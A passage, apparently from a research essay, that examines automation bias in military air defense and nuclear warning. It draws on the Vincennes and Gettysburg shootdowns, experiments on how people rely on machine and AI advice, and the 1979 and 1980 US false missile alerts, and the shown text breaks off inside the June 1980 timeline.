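The tapes show that the aircraft was climbing, but they do not show that Aegis identified it as an airliner. Kahn and colleagues give a common summary of the case when they write that Aegis worked correctly and identified the aircraft as a civilian one climbing after takeoff. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, and that this was still left to human judgment.

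Aegis had the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and Mode III code. These fitted an airliner but did not rule out a fighter, because any aircraft can transmit Mode III and Iranian military aircraft sometimes followed commercial air routes. The operator had labeled the track "unknown, assumed enemy" because a standing order applied that label to every track originating in Iran. A sailor who checked Aegis for the aircraft's identity would therefore have seen a hostile one, first because of the order and later because of the mistaken F-14 report. General George Crist of Central Command afterward directed that the order be corrected.

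The altitude was available but inconvenient to use. The four large screens at the front of the room could not show it in real time, so the crew read it off small console displays, which showed the number but not whether it was rising or falling. Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* that Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the company that built Aegis, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator of how fast altitude was changing. The managers objected that display space was short and that the radar might not support the calculation. Without the indicator, an operator had to remember an earlier reading and subtract.

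The tapes also point to a possible source of wrong numbers. *Vincennes* and the frigate *Sides* had each assigned the airliner a track number, and the *Vincennes*'s system soon replaced its own number, 4474, with the one from *Sides*. Three minutes later a British warship's data link used 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away. One *Vincennes* operator selected that track for five seconds, when the aircraft was flying at 448 knots. Two of the crew later remembered the airliner flying at 445 to 450 knots, though its recorded speed never passed about 385. Fogarty concluded that tracks had not been mixed up on the data link, and the similar speeds may be a coincidence. But the investigators could not recover which data Rogers and his closest advisers had called up on their own consoles.

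### Scenario fulfillment

The tapes and the testimony differed so much that Fogarty asked the Navy for medical advice. A psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people who have decided what is happening unconsciously reject or distort evidence that does not fit. The coordinator believed an F-14 was coming to join the gunboats' attack. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship and ignoring warnings, and an attacker would be expected to dive. On this theory, the coordinator reported a dive because it fit that belief.

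The crew's expectations had some basis in experience. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But crews challenged only aircraft they already found suspicious, and more than a thousand airliners crossed the region every week. A sailor whose experience came mainly from challenges could easily have underestimated how often an aircraft leaving Bandar Abbas would be civilian.

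Scenario fulfillment explains why the errors all made the aircraft look more dangerous. But the medical team arrived after the hearings had closed, and Fogarty did not rule out more mundane explanations. The coordinator might have called out only the range, which was falling, and listeners might have mistaken the numbers for altitudes, or the coordinator might have read the wrong figure from the console. *Machine Failing* cites later analyses that put more weight on overload and awkward displays than on any collective bias.

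Three other crew members supported the report of a descent, but Crowe doubted that they had all reached that conclusion independently. They shared crowded voice circuits and had heard the same warnings. One supervisor recalled the aircraft at 7,800 feet and six miles away, which Fogarty matched to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling into the sea. Some of the testimony about a dive may therefore have been an accurate memory of the crash, misplaced in time by less than a minute.

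These possible causes can reinforce each other. When a display makes altitude hard to follow, people are more likely to rely on what they expect to see, and once one person has shouted a wrong figure, others have less reason to work out the altitude themselves.

The senior officers disagreed about whether the false report of a descent mattered. Crist thought it might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it settled the issue, and did not think the Mode II mistake was critical either. Without the Mode II mistake, he argued, the aircraft would have remained "assumed hostile" and Rogers would have had to treat it much the same. If Crowe was right, accurate readings would not have saved the airliner, because the label it received at takeoff and its failure to answer were enough. Rogers's conduct at 20 miles suggests otherwise. He had permission to fire and advice to do so, but waited because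 the ship's sensors had picked up no radar signals from the supposed fighter. He was still responding to evidence, so a correct report that the aircraft was climbing might have made him wait longer. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

The crew's mistakes reached the top of the chain of command. In his first public account, Crowe described an aircraft diving from between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and flying outside its normal air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The tapes later showed that it was climbing inside the corridor. Crowe and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced that nobody would face discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Carlucci also directed Central Command to withdraw an administrative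 censure it had issued, according to the memorandum attached to the U.S. Department of Defense report.

### The *Gettysburg* and the missing identities

At about 2 a.m. on December 22, 2024, Navy fighters were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Hours earlier, the carrier's strike group had launched its first attack on the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg* had expected. The crew, which was responsible for the group's air defense, mistook a returning F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, which describes the investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

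The jet's two crew members saw the missile turn toward them and ejected just before it hit, and both survived. The cruiser fired a second missile at another F/A-18, whose pilot accelerated with a hand on the ejection handle. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times.

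The ship normally had two good ways to recognize these aircraft. One was IFF, and the other was Link 16, a data network on which friendly aircraft report their position and identity. Both had been failing for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed old replies or left out those in Mode 5, a newer encrypted military mode. Sometimes the replies did not match tracks from the network ships use to share radar data. Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening and come back more than two hours before the shootdown, so a person checking whether the network was up might have been reassured. The returning jets appeared as "unknown" rather than friendly.

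In a silent loss of inputs like this one, the system keeps displaying tracks, but some of the information needed to identify them has stopped arriving, and nothing on the screen makes that obvious. An aircraft's absence from Link 16 would seem to confirm a missing IFF reply, but if both systems are faulty, their agreement is not evidence that the aircraft is hostile.

The Washington Times (2025) reported that the crew in the combat information center changed shifts while the jets were on their way back, and that the new operators did not know IFF was failing. Other sailors had seen it fail repeatedly, but the information had not traveled properly up the chain of command. Investigators wrote of an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working.

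The watch also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. Some of the night's strike jets had switched to defending the group against drones and missiles, which surprised the captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors. The *Gettysburg* had taken no part in planning the strike. Its radar coverage was reduced until shortly before the engagement because its helicopter was landing, and the radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. Because the watch thought the friendly jets were back on the carrier, an unidentified object flying toward the ships looked like another Houthi missile.

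Investigators counted "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Elsewhere in the strike group, a military lawyer was the first to notice the problem, after seeing friendly symbols on what the watch had called a cruise missile. Then someone said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." According to Air Force Times, the battle watch captain, who supervised the watch, gave no order to break off or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. TWZ also describes calls to cease fire that the *Gettysburg*'s crew ignored or did not hear. The ship fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a prompt order would probably have come too late for the first jet. But the delay mattered for any aircraft still in the air, including the third one the ship had targeted.

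The cruiser and the carrier had little practice working together. The *Gettysburg* had operated with its strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown, and it had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only three or four days earlier. Officers who had worked with the carrier every night might have had a better sense of when its jets returned and known whom to call about an unexpected contact.

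Investigators still faulted Hodges, the captain in 2024. They concluded that his decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him, though some of what led to it was outside his control. The Navy removed him from command about a month after the shootdown. This was a harsher test than the one Rogers faced in 1988, when Fogarty asked whether he had acted prudently on the information his crew gave him. Hodges might have had a better defense under that earlier test. If Rogers had been judged on all the information available to him, he would have had to answer for the altitude shown on the consoles around him.

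The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, weak backup among the crew and poor cohesion in the group, but does not mention the equipment. A senior officer told reporters that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and had appeared across the fleet, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software. Better teamwork might have caught the error on the *Gettysburg*, but other ships had been relying on the same faulty software.

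### Is it safer when people decide?

The two cruisers failed differently from the Patriot batteries and from each other. The Patriot crews acted on false output from their computers. On the *Vincennes*, the main system tracked the aircraft accurately, but people misidentified it and reported a descent that never happened. On the *Gettysburg*, the crew trusted an air picture that had lost some of its most important inputs. The closest Patriot case is the Tornado's missing IFF reply, but that fault was aboard the aircraft and the battery could not have known about it. The *Gettysburg*'s fault was in its own equipment, and some of its sailors had already seen it.

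Kahn and colleagues treat the *Vincennes* as a case of bias against automation, or under-trust. The crew did ignore correct machine output, but the U.S. Department of Defense investigation contains little sign that they did so because they doubted Aegis. The air warfare adviser didn't look at the correct altitude, which was within view, because a trusted colleague was already shouting one. The crew identified the airliner as an F-14 because they too readily believed an instrument's false Mode II reading. Telling them to trust the machine more would have helped with the altitude but not with the Mode II reading.

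These accidents don't show whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer. The two Patriot shootdowns came less than two weeks apart and the two Aegis shootdowns 36 years apart, but the *Vincennes* alone killed almost a hundred times as many people as both Patriot accidents combined. Calculating either system's error rate would require knowing how many friendly and civilian aircraft it had tracked under threat, and Kahn and colleagues don't give that count. They conclude only that both approaches carry risks.

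The cases give better evidence about which errors a human decision can prevent. The clearest benefit is Rogers's pause at 20 miles, because a system set to fire at hostile tracks within that range would not have waited for the electronic evidence to make sense. Requiring a captain's decision also guards against accidents like the 2003 shootdown of a Navy F/A-18, in which an officer released a weapon while believing he had only prepared it. The two cruiser shootdowns were not accidents of this kind, because the person in command meant to shoot.

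Extra steps did not by themselves make the crew reconsider. On the *Vincennes*, one operator pressed the button requesting a fire-control radar for the target more than 20 times before the firing key was turned. The requests failed because the officer who had to give authorization, who had not finished qualifying for the post, was pressing the wrong buttons and repeatedly got a message to select a weapon. The crew spent more than a minute trying to complete the launch and did not use that time to check whether the aircraft was an F-14.

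More automation might have spared the airliner, at least under the rules active that day. The *Vincennes*'s automatic identification rule applied to aircraft flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, at least about three times the airliner's speed, and no target set off the ship's alert rules during the engagement. But a program set to fire at any approaching track labeled "assumed enemy" could have shot the airliner down sooner, because a person had ordered that label for it from the start. On the *Gettysburg*, relying more on the computer would not have helped without the missing identities.

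Even in a service that prefers human decisions, the captain may have little direct part in identifying the target. Rogers ran his ship by what the Navy calls command by negation, in which subordinates proceed unless the commander objects. He was in much the same position as a Patriot operator supervising an automatic engagement. A capable team reported its conclusions to him, and he had minutes, during a gunfight, to notice if one was wrong.

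## What do experiments show about how people use machine advice?

An accident inquiry can establish that a crew believed a wrong label, but not what the crew would have done without the computer. Experimenters can get closer to an answer by giving a decision aid to one group and not another, making the aid fail at chosen moments, and counting how many people notice.

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments on automation bias, in which 80 undergraduates used a simple flight simulator. Skitka writes in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that each student had to track a moving target with a joystick and press buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft symbol passed a marker on a map. Half the students had a monitoring aid that announced these events and indicated which buttons to press. The experimenters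 told these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Each student faced 100 events in a little over an hour. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
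| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 routine events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41 percent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 percent of them. The aided students also followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions it gave, even though the same screen showed accurate gauges. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six wrong instructions, and only one followed none.

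These students underestimated the aid. It announced 94 percent of events, but they guessed about 81 percent, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by a similar amount. Automation bias evidently does not require believing the machine is infallible, and asking operators how much they trust a system may reveal little about how they will use it.

The aided group still scored higher overall, with about 11 more correct responses on the routine events and about six fewer on the 12 events where the aid failed. The aid would be worth having if all errors were equally serious, but in air defense one of the rare errors can destroy an airliner.

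### Would professionals do better?

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested professional pilots rather than undergraduates working for course credit, who may not have tried very hard. The pilots flew simulated aircraft in which computer screens replaced most of the older dials. In one scenario, the computer reported an engine fire that did not exist. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although the researchers had reminded them of five other indicators of a real fire.

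The pilots had some reason for their decision, since a real engine fire can kill everyone aboard and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. But they could have checked the other indicators, and they were experienced enough to know what those indicators meant.

Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that the simulator had never displayed. Several of the *Vincennes* crew likewise recalled an airliner diving when it had been climbing. After such a decision, people may honestly report evidence they never had, which makes it hard for investigators to tell whether anyone checked the machine's advice.

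### Why do people stop checking?

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, traced both omission and commission errors largely to attention. A person with several jobs to do gives less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling, and a long run of correct outputs makes this seem safe. People use the machine's output as a shortcut instead of gathering and weighing the raw data. Some look at the right instrument but fail to take in what it shows.

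People who save attention on one task do not necessarily use it on another. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid followed the moving target no better than students without it, and found the session just as difficult.

A commission error can arise in at least two ways. A person may act without looking for other evidence, which Skitka calls a "short-circuited analysis", or may see contrary evidence and give it less weight than the machine's advice. A more prominent gauge might help someone who never looked at it, but would do little for someone who looked and believed the computer anyway. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" for a related reason. The term suggests that the operator is simply too trusting, so organizations respond with training or new procedures, which do not address every cause.

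People may also defer to a machine partly to spread responsibility for a bad outcome. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes this as "moral buffering". The motive is plausible in a military organization, although the paper's own experiment, described below, did not find people deferring.

### What makes the problem better or worse?

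A more reliable machine can make automation bias worse. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that fails once in a thousand uses may therefore be harder to supervise than one that fails once in ten. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a related problem, because their training had taught them to trust the computer.

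Frequent false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots flew a simulated aircraft while a display warned them of nearby traffic. As the alerts became less reliable, the pilots complied with them less and did better at the flying task. Ignoring an unreliable alarm can be a reasonable use of attention, as long as the person can still recognize when it is right.

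A failure also lowers people's trust in an aid, and their reliance on it, more than a period of correct operation raises them. This helps explain why the officers of one Patriot battery ignored fifteen missile tracks the day after their unit had mistakenly shot down a Navy jet.

Other tasks and time pressure limit how much people can check a machine's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency mainly where people had several tasks at once. This fits the *Vincennes*, whose captain was fighting gunboats when the airliner approached, better than it fits a quiet night in a Patriot control station. Skitka's students were also busy, with an event about every 40 seconds, so their results are better evidence about divided attention than about how a long, uneventful watch dulls attention.

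Expertise can help people catch errors, but only if they use it. Wrong AI suggestions have made radiologists at every level of experience read mammograms less accurately, although the less experienced were more likely to follow the AI. In some research, however, experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects novices and experts alike, and that simple practice does not cure complacency. An expert who has watched a system work for years also has more reason than a novice to expect it to work again.

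### Does knowing about AI help?

Knowledge of the machine is different from expertise in the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that people who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would overrate both the technology and their understanding of it, and people who know a great deal would rely on it more appropriately. The second prediction draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with slight knowledge of a subject to overestimate their competence.

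Researchers tested the prediction on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice attempts with feedback, each person completed ten rounds. They had seven or ten seconds to answer, and some of the aircraft's features were partly or entirely hidden.

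In most rounds, a supposed teammate then offered an identification, and the participant could keep or change the original answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. A control condition included no advice.

Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. The percentages below are Horowitz and Kahn's estimates of how often people with different AI backgrounds changed their answers after advice from an AI. Familiarity means having heard or read about AI, knowledge is measured with two quiz questions, and experience covers programming and the use of AI products.

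| AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Reliance did rise and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted, but the fall is less certain than the rise. In their model, a person's combined background score, *B*, runs from 0 to 1 and changes the log-odds of switching by

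1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

This expression peaks when *B* is about 0.42. Three-quarters of the participants scored below about 0.31, so by this estimate most of them were on the rising part of the curve. Nobody scored above 0.86, and only 25 people answered both quiz questions correctly. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, close to the average score of 0.22. The pattern may well be real, but few participants knew enough about AI to show what happens at high scores.

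The curve also measures reliance, which is not always a mistake. A participant who switched to correct advice counted the same as one who switched to wrong advice. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice identifications right, little better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser with extensive training.

Some separate evidence suggests that knowledge of AI improved judgment. Horowitz and Kahn examined cases in which AI advice led people who had done poorly during practice to switch from a right answer to a wrong one, or from a wrong answer to a right one. The share of switches to the right answer rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased.

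Other influences were modest. People switched after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in harder rounds. Those who got every practice round right switched in 18 percent of rounds after AI advice, while those who got none right switched in over 25 percent. Confidence in their own ability therefore gave people some protection against bad advice, but it would also have led them to reject good advice.

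### How do military personnel respond?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. When the AI was wrong in the easier rounds, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the civilians. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right.

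The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 percent. The statistical comparison adjusts for practice scores and general AI background, but cannot separate the effect of West Point's training from the effect of whom West Point admits. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

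Both groups seemed to reject correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, but the measure is too doubtful to be strong evidence of under-trust, which researchers often call algorithm aversion. The paper counts 229 rejections by cadets in 516 rounds. That is close to the expected total of about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier rounds each, advice in four-ninths of them). The 516 therefore appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right, and keeping a correct answer in that case is not a rejection of advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin also note that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in the original answer.

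*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, offers better evidence that soldiers can be wary of machines. It used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky, who conducted the research with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The team found no evidence of automation bias.

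This result matters because much writing on military AI assumes that soldiers will approve whatever the computer recommends. But the experiment compared trust in a machine with trust in a person, and participants could prefer the human source and still accept too many of the machine's mistakes. Testing this would require giving participants recommendations that the researchers know are wrong, as Skitka's experiment did, and counting how many people caught them.

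Reports from the war in Gaza suggested much heavier reliance. *Black Box Warfare* mentions claims that operators approved targets from Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early reporting was probably mistaken, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators' orders mattered more than their psychology, much as the rules of engagement mattered in the Tornado shootdown.

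Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers video clips of a person approaching friendly troops, and asked them to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. The labels had no detectable effect on the trainees' decisions, so the experiment found neither deference to machine advice nor aversion to it. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees were confident enough in what they saw to disregard the labels. An experiment this size could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a strong tendency to obey the labels.

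The trainees could see whether the person was holding a rifle or a camera, whereas a Patriot crew could not see the Tornado and knew about it mostly from a symbol on a screen. People may find it much easier to disregard AI advice when they have their own direct evidence than when the evidence also comes from the machine.

People may also be more likely to follow a machine's advice when doing so seems cautious. Research cited by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin finds that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. An officer who rejects an AI's proposal to bomb a building seems to be choosing the cautious option, whereas a pilot with an engine-fire warning is being cautious by obeying it. A crew that believes a missile is approaching may feel the same way about firing. This difference could explain why one group resists a machine and another follows it, but these experiments did not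 test this directly.

Evidence from senior officers is scarcer and more indirect. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. The officers judged hypothetical AI systems with varying features, which let Lushenko estimate how much each feature affected their trust. They trusted a system more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise, kept some human control and had international oversight. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) also reported that service members had doubts about working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-peer adversary.

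These preferences are evidence about whether the military will adopt such systems, but weaker evidence about what an officer would do with an alarming assessment and a few minutes to judge it. The students in Skitka's study underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed most of its wrong instructions.

### Do explanations and stated confidence help?

People have little basis for questioning a label that comes without reasons. Reasons might make an AI's errors easier to find, or might just make it more persuasive. Shereshevsky writes that in the Israeli experiments, giving participants more detailed information removed the gap between the AI and the human intelligence officers. That is an improvement only if the AI deserves as much trust as the officers do. According to the abstract reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, explanations also led people to evaluate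 recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite other research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely.

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

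Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or when the model provided sources. An explanation can therefore help someone who looks for faults in it or checks its sources. A reader with three minutes to assess a warning may only have time to notice that the explanation sounds reasonable.

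Newer models are more accurate than those in the 2025 experiments, so overestimating them will lead to fewer mistakes in ordinary use. But users will also see fewer errors, and Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that they would then check less. A wrong answer from a very good model may also be harder to recognize, since the model will usually give reasons as well written as those for a right one.

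Claims about a system's reliability can also affect how people use its advice. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, describing an AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points. West Point cadets responded more strongly, switching nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser, human or AI, as for one still in testing. The researchers in the cadet experiment set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the well-tested adviser was no more likely to be right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin treat the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it would be sensible in ordinary life. But the cadets could not tell from the description that the testing made no difference to accuracy, just as an officer may have no way to check a contractor's testing.

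### Are people and AI better together?

A person in the loop is expected to improve on the machine's judgment. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024), whose work Lushenko cites, pooled the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, and there were gains in tasks that involved creating content.

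Adding the AI tended to help when people outperformed it, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. To improve on a better AI, a person has to recognize when it is wrong and otherwise accept its answer, which people are not very good at doing.

In Skitka's experiment, the aid gave correct instructions for 88 of the 100 events, so someone who always obeyed it and never looked at a gauge would have scored 88. The students who used it averaged 88.67, although the screen showed all the information they needed to score much higher. They gained points by catching some of its failures but lost almost as many by responding incorrectly when it was right.

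A person can still be useful where the machine scores better. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, so a person who lowers it slightly might still prevent the rare error that matters most. How human and machine errors combine depends on whether people and machines fail on the same cases and on how rare the event is.

### How close do the experiments come to nuclear warning?

None of these experiments was designed to test the officers who assess nuclear warnings. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed the general public, Skitka tested undergraduates, and the West Point cadets averaged 23 years old. Lushenko's survey, the only study aimed at senior officers, measured their trust but did not test their decisions. The participants also usually worked alone, whereas a nuclear warning would pass through a team and then a conference, where one person could correct another's mistake or reinforce it, as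 happened on the *Vincennes*.

The stakes were small. West Point cadets received bonus points worth 0.1 percent of a course for taking part. The Israeli experiments used realistic military decisions, but participants knew nobody would die if they approved a strike.

The machines also failed much more often than a warning system should. Skitka's aid failed 12 times in about an hour, and the advisers in the aircraft experiments were wrong about half the time. A warning officer could serve for years without seeing a serious error and will almost certainly never see a nuclear attack. The research on reliability suggests that such an officer would check the machine less carefully than the students did. The Israeli results suggest that the officer would also be more cautious about acting on its advice, because the potential harm is enormous. Experimenters could study rarer failures by running the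 test for weeks, but they would still have no way to convince participants that millions of lives depended on the answer.

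## What stopped the nuclear false alarms?

False alarms have tested warning officers under stakes that no experiment could create. In November 1979 and June 1980, American computers reported Soviet missile attacks that were not happening. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported American launches, and in January 1995 a Russian radar picked up a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile fired from a submarine. Nobody launched a nuclear weapon in response. The American officers could check the warnings against satellite and radar data that had not passed through the faulty computers. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged the 1983 warning, had much less evidence for checking it.

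### The two-sensor rule and the conferences

After the June 1980 alarms, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members to investigate. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes a process that starts with infrared satellites, which compare the heat they detect with the known signatures of Soviet missiles. The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also pick up natural events that look similar. Ground radars then check the satellite reports. This two-sensor rule works because few things cause false detections in both kinds of sensor at once. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can resemble a rocket's exhaust but gives a radar nothing to track. An old rocket body falling out of orbit can look like a missile on radar, but the satellites won't detect a launch plume.

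A real attack should also reach the sensors in a predictable order. Satellites detect it first, coastal radars pick up submarine missiles within minutes, and northern radars pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. A radar called PARCS comes last, near the end of the flight. In June 1978, a computer error at PARCS set off a seven-minute emergency call. William Odom, military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined many of these calls. In *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978), he told the White House that an attack had seemed very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS was so late in the sequence.

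Four command posts judged the data together. The most important was NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The others were the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, and the Pentagon's main and alternate command centers. They met by telephone in up to three stages:

1. In a missile display conference, the duty officers compared what their screens showed. It ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America.
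2. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it set off early steps to protect the forces, such as preparing airborne command posts for takeoff.
3. A missile attack conference would have added the president. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened one.

The first stage, the missile display conference, was routine. Hart and Goldwater's figures for the eighteen months to June 1980 average about seven a day. Only 147 of these conferences concerned a possible threat to North America, and the command posts held four threat assessment conferences in the same period.

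One of the four false alarms took place early on October 3, 1979, when a West Coast radar indicated that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the Pentagon's duty officer should technically have started a call that included Brzezinski and the defense secretary. The officer considered it, but no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit.

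Odom found it chilling to hear NORAD repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while four or five minutes remained. A few weeks earlier, the PARCS radar had also reported high confidence in a track, which was accurate but belonged to another piece of falling debris. Both radars had detected real objects, and the mistake was to treat them as possible missiles. A listener who heard "high confidence" could not tell whether it meant that a radar had detected an object or that an attack was under way.

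### A simulated attack on live screens

On November 9, 1979, NORAD's screens showed a massive Soviet attack, which the National Security Archive puts at 1,400 missiles. The computers automatically sent the same picture to SAC and the Pentagon, where an officer opened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him.

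Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation for Carter to read. Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed contradictions in less than a minute. The infrared satellites were working normally and showed no launches, and the working radars detected none of the more than 200 submarine missiles on NORAD's display. By Brown's account, the conference rejected the warning in under six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that eight minutes passed between the first appearance of the data and NORAD's assessment. Both times are much shorter than the flight time of an intercontinental missile, but a missile from a submarine close to the coast might have landed by then.

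Accounts also differ on how far the alert spread. Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Although Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, he wrote within two weeks of the event and had access to the commands' reports, so his version is probably more reliable on this point.

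According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the false attack came from software that NORAD was testing on its computers, and it crossed into the live warning display in a way nobody could explain. The more common explanation is that somebody loaded a training tape by mistake. After four months of investigation, Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported that tests could not reproduce the failure, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing software, but did not get the money.

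### The failed chip

The next alarms came from a test message that NORAD continually sent to the other command posts to confirm that its lines to them were open. The message had the format of a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In mid-1980 a chip in the communications equipment began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random. On May 28, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, and the display at the Pentagon's alternate command center showed 9,000. Both displays cleared within seconds and nobody acted, although NORAD began an investigation.

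The main alarm came early on June 3, 1980. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the timeline below from declassified papers.

| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's display shows two submarine missiles, then 200 |
| 2 | SAC orders its alert crews to board their aircraft and start the engines |
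| 3 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 4 | SAC's display has cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard |
| 6 | SAC's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
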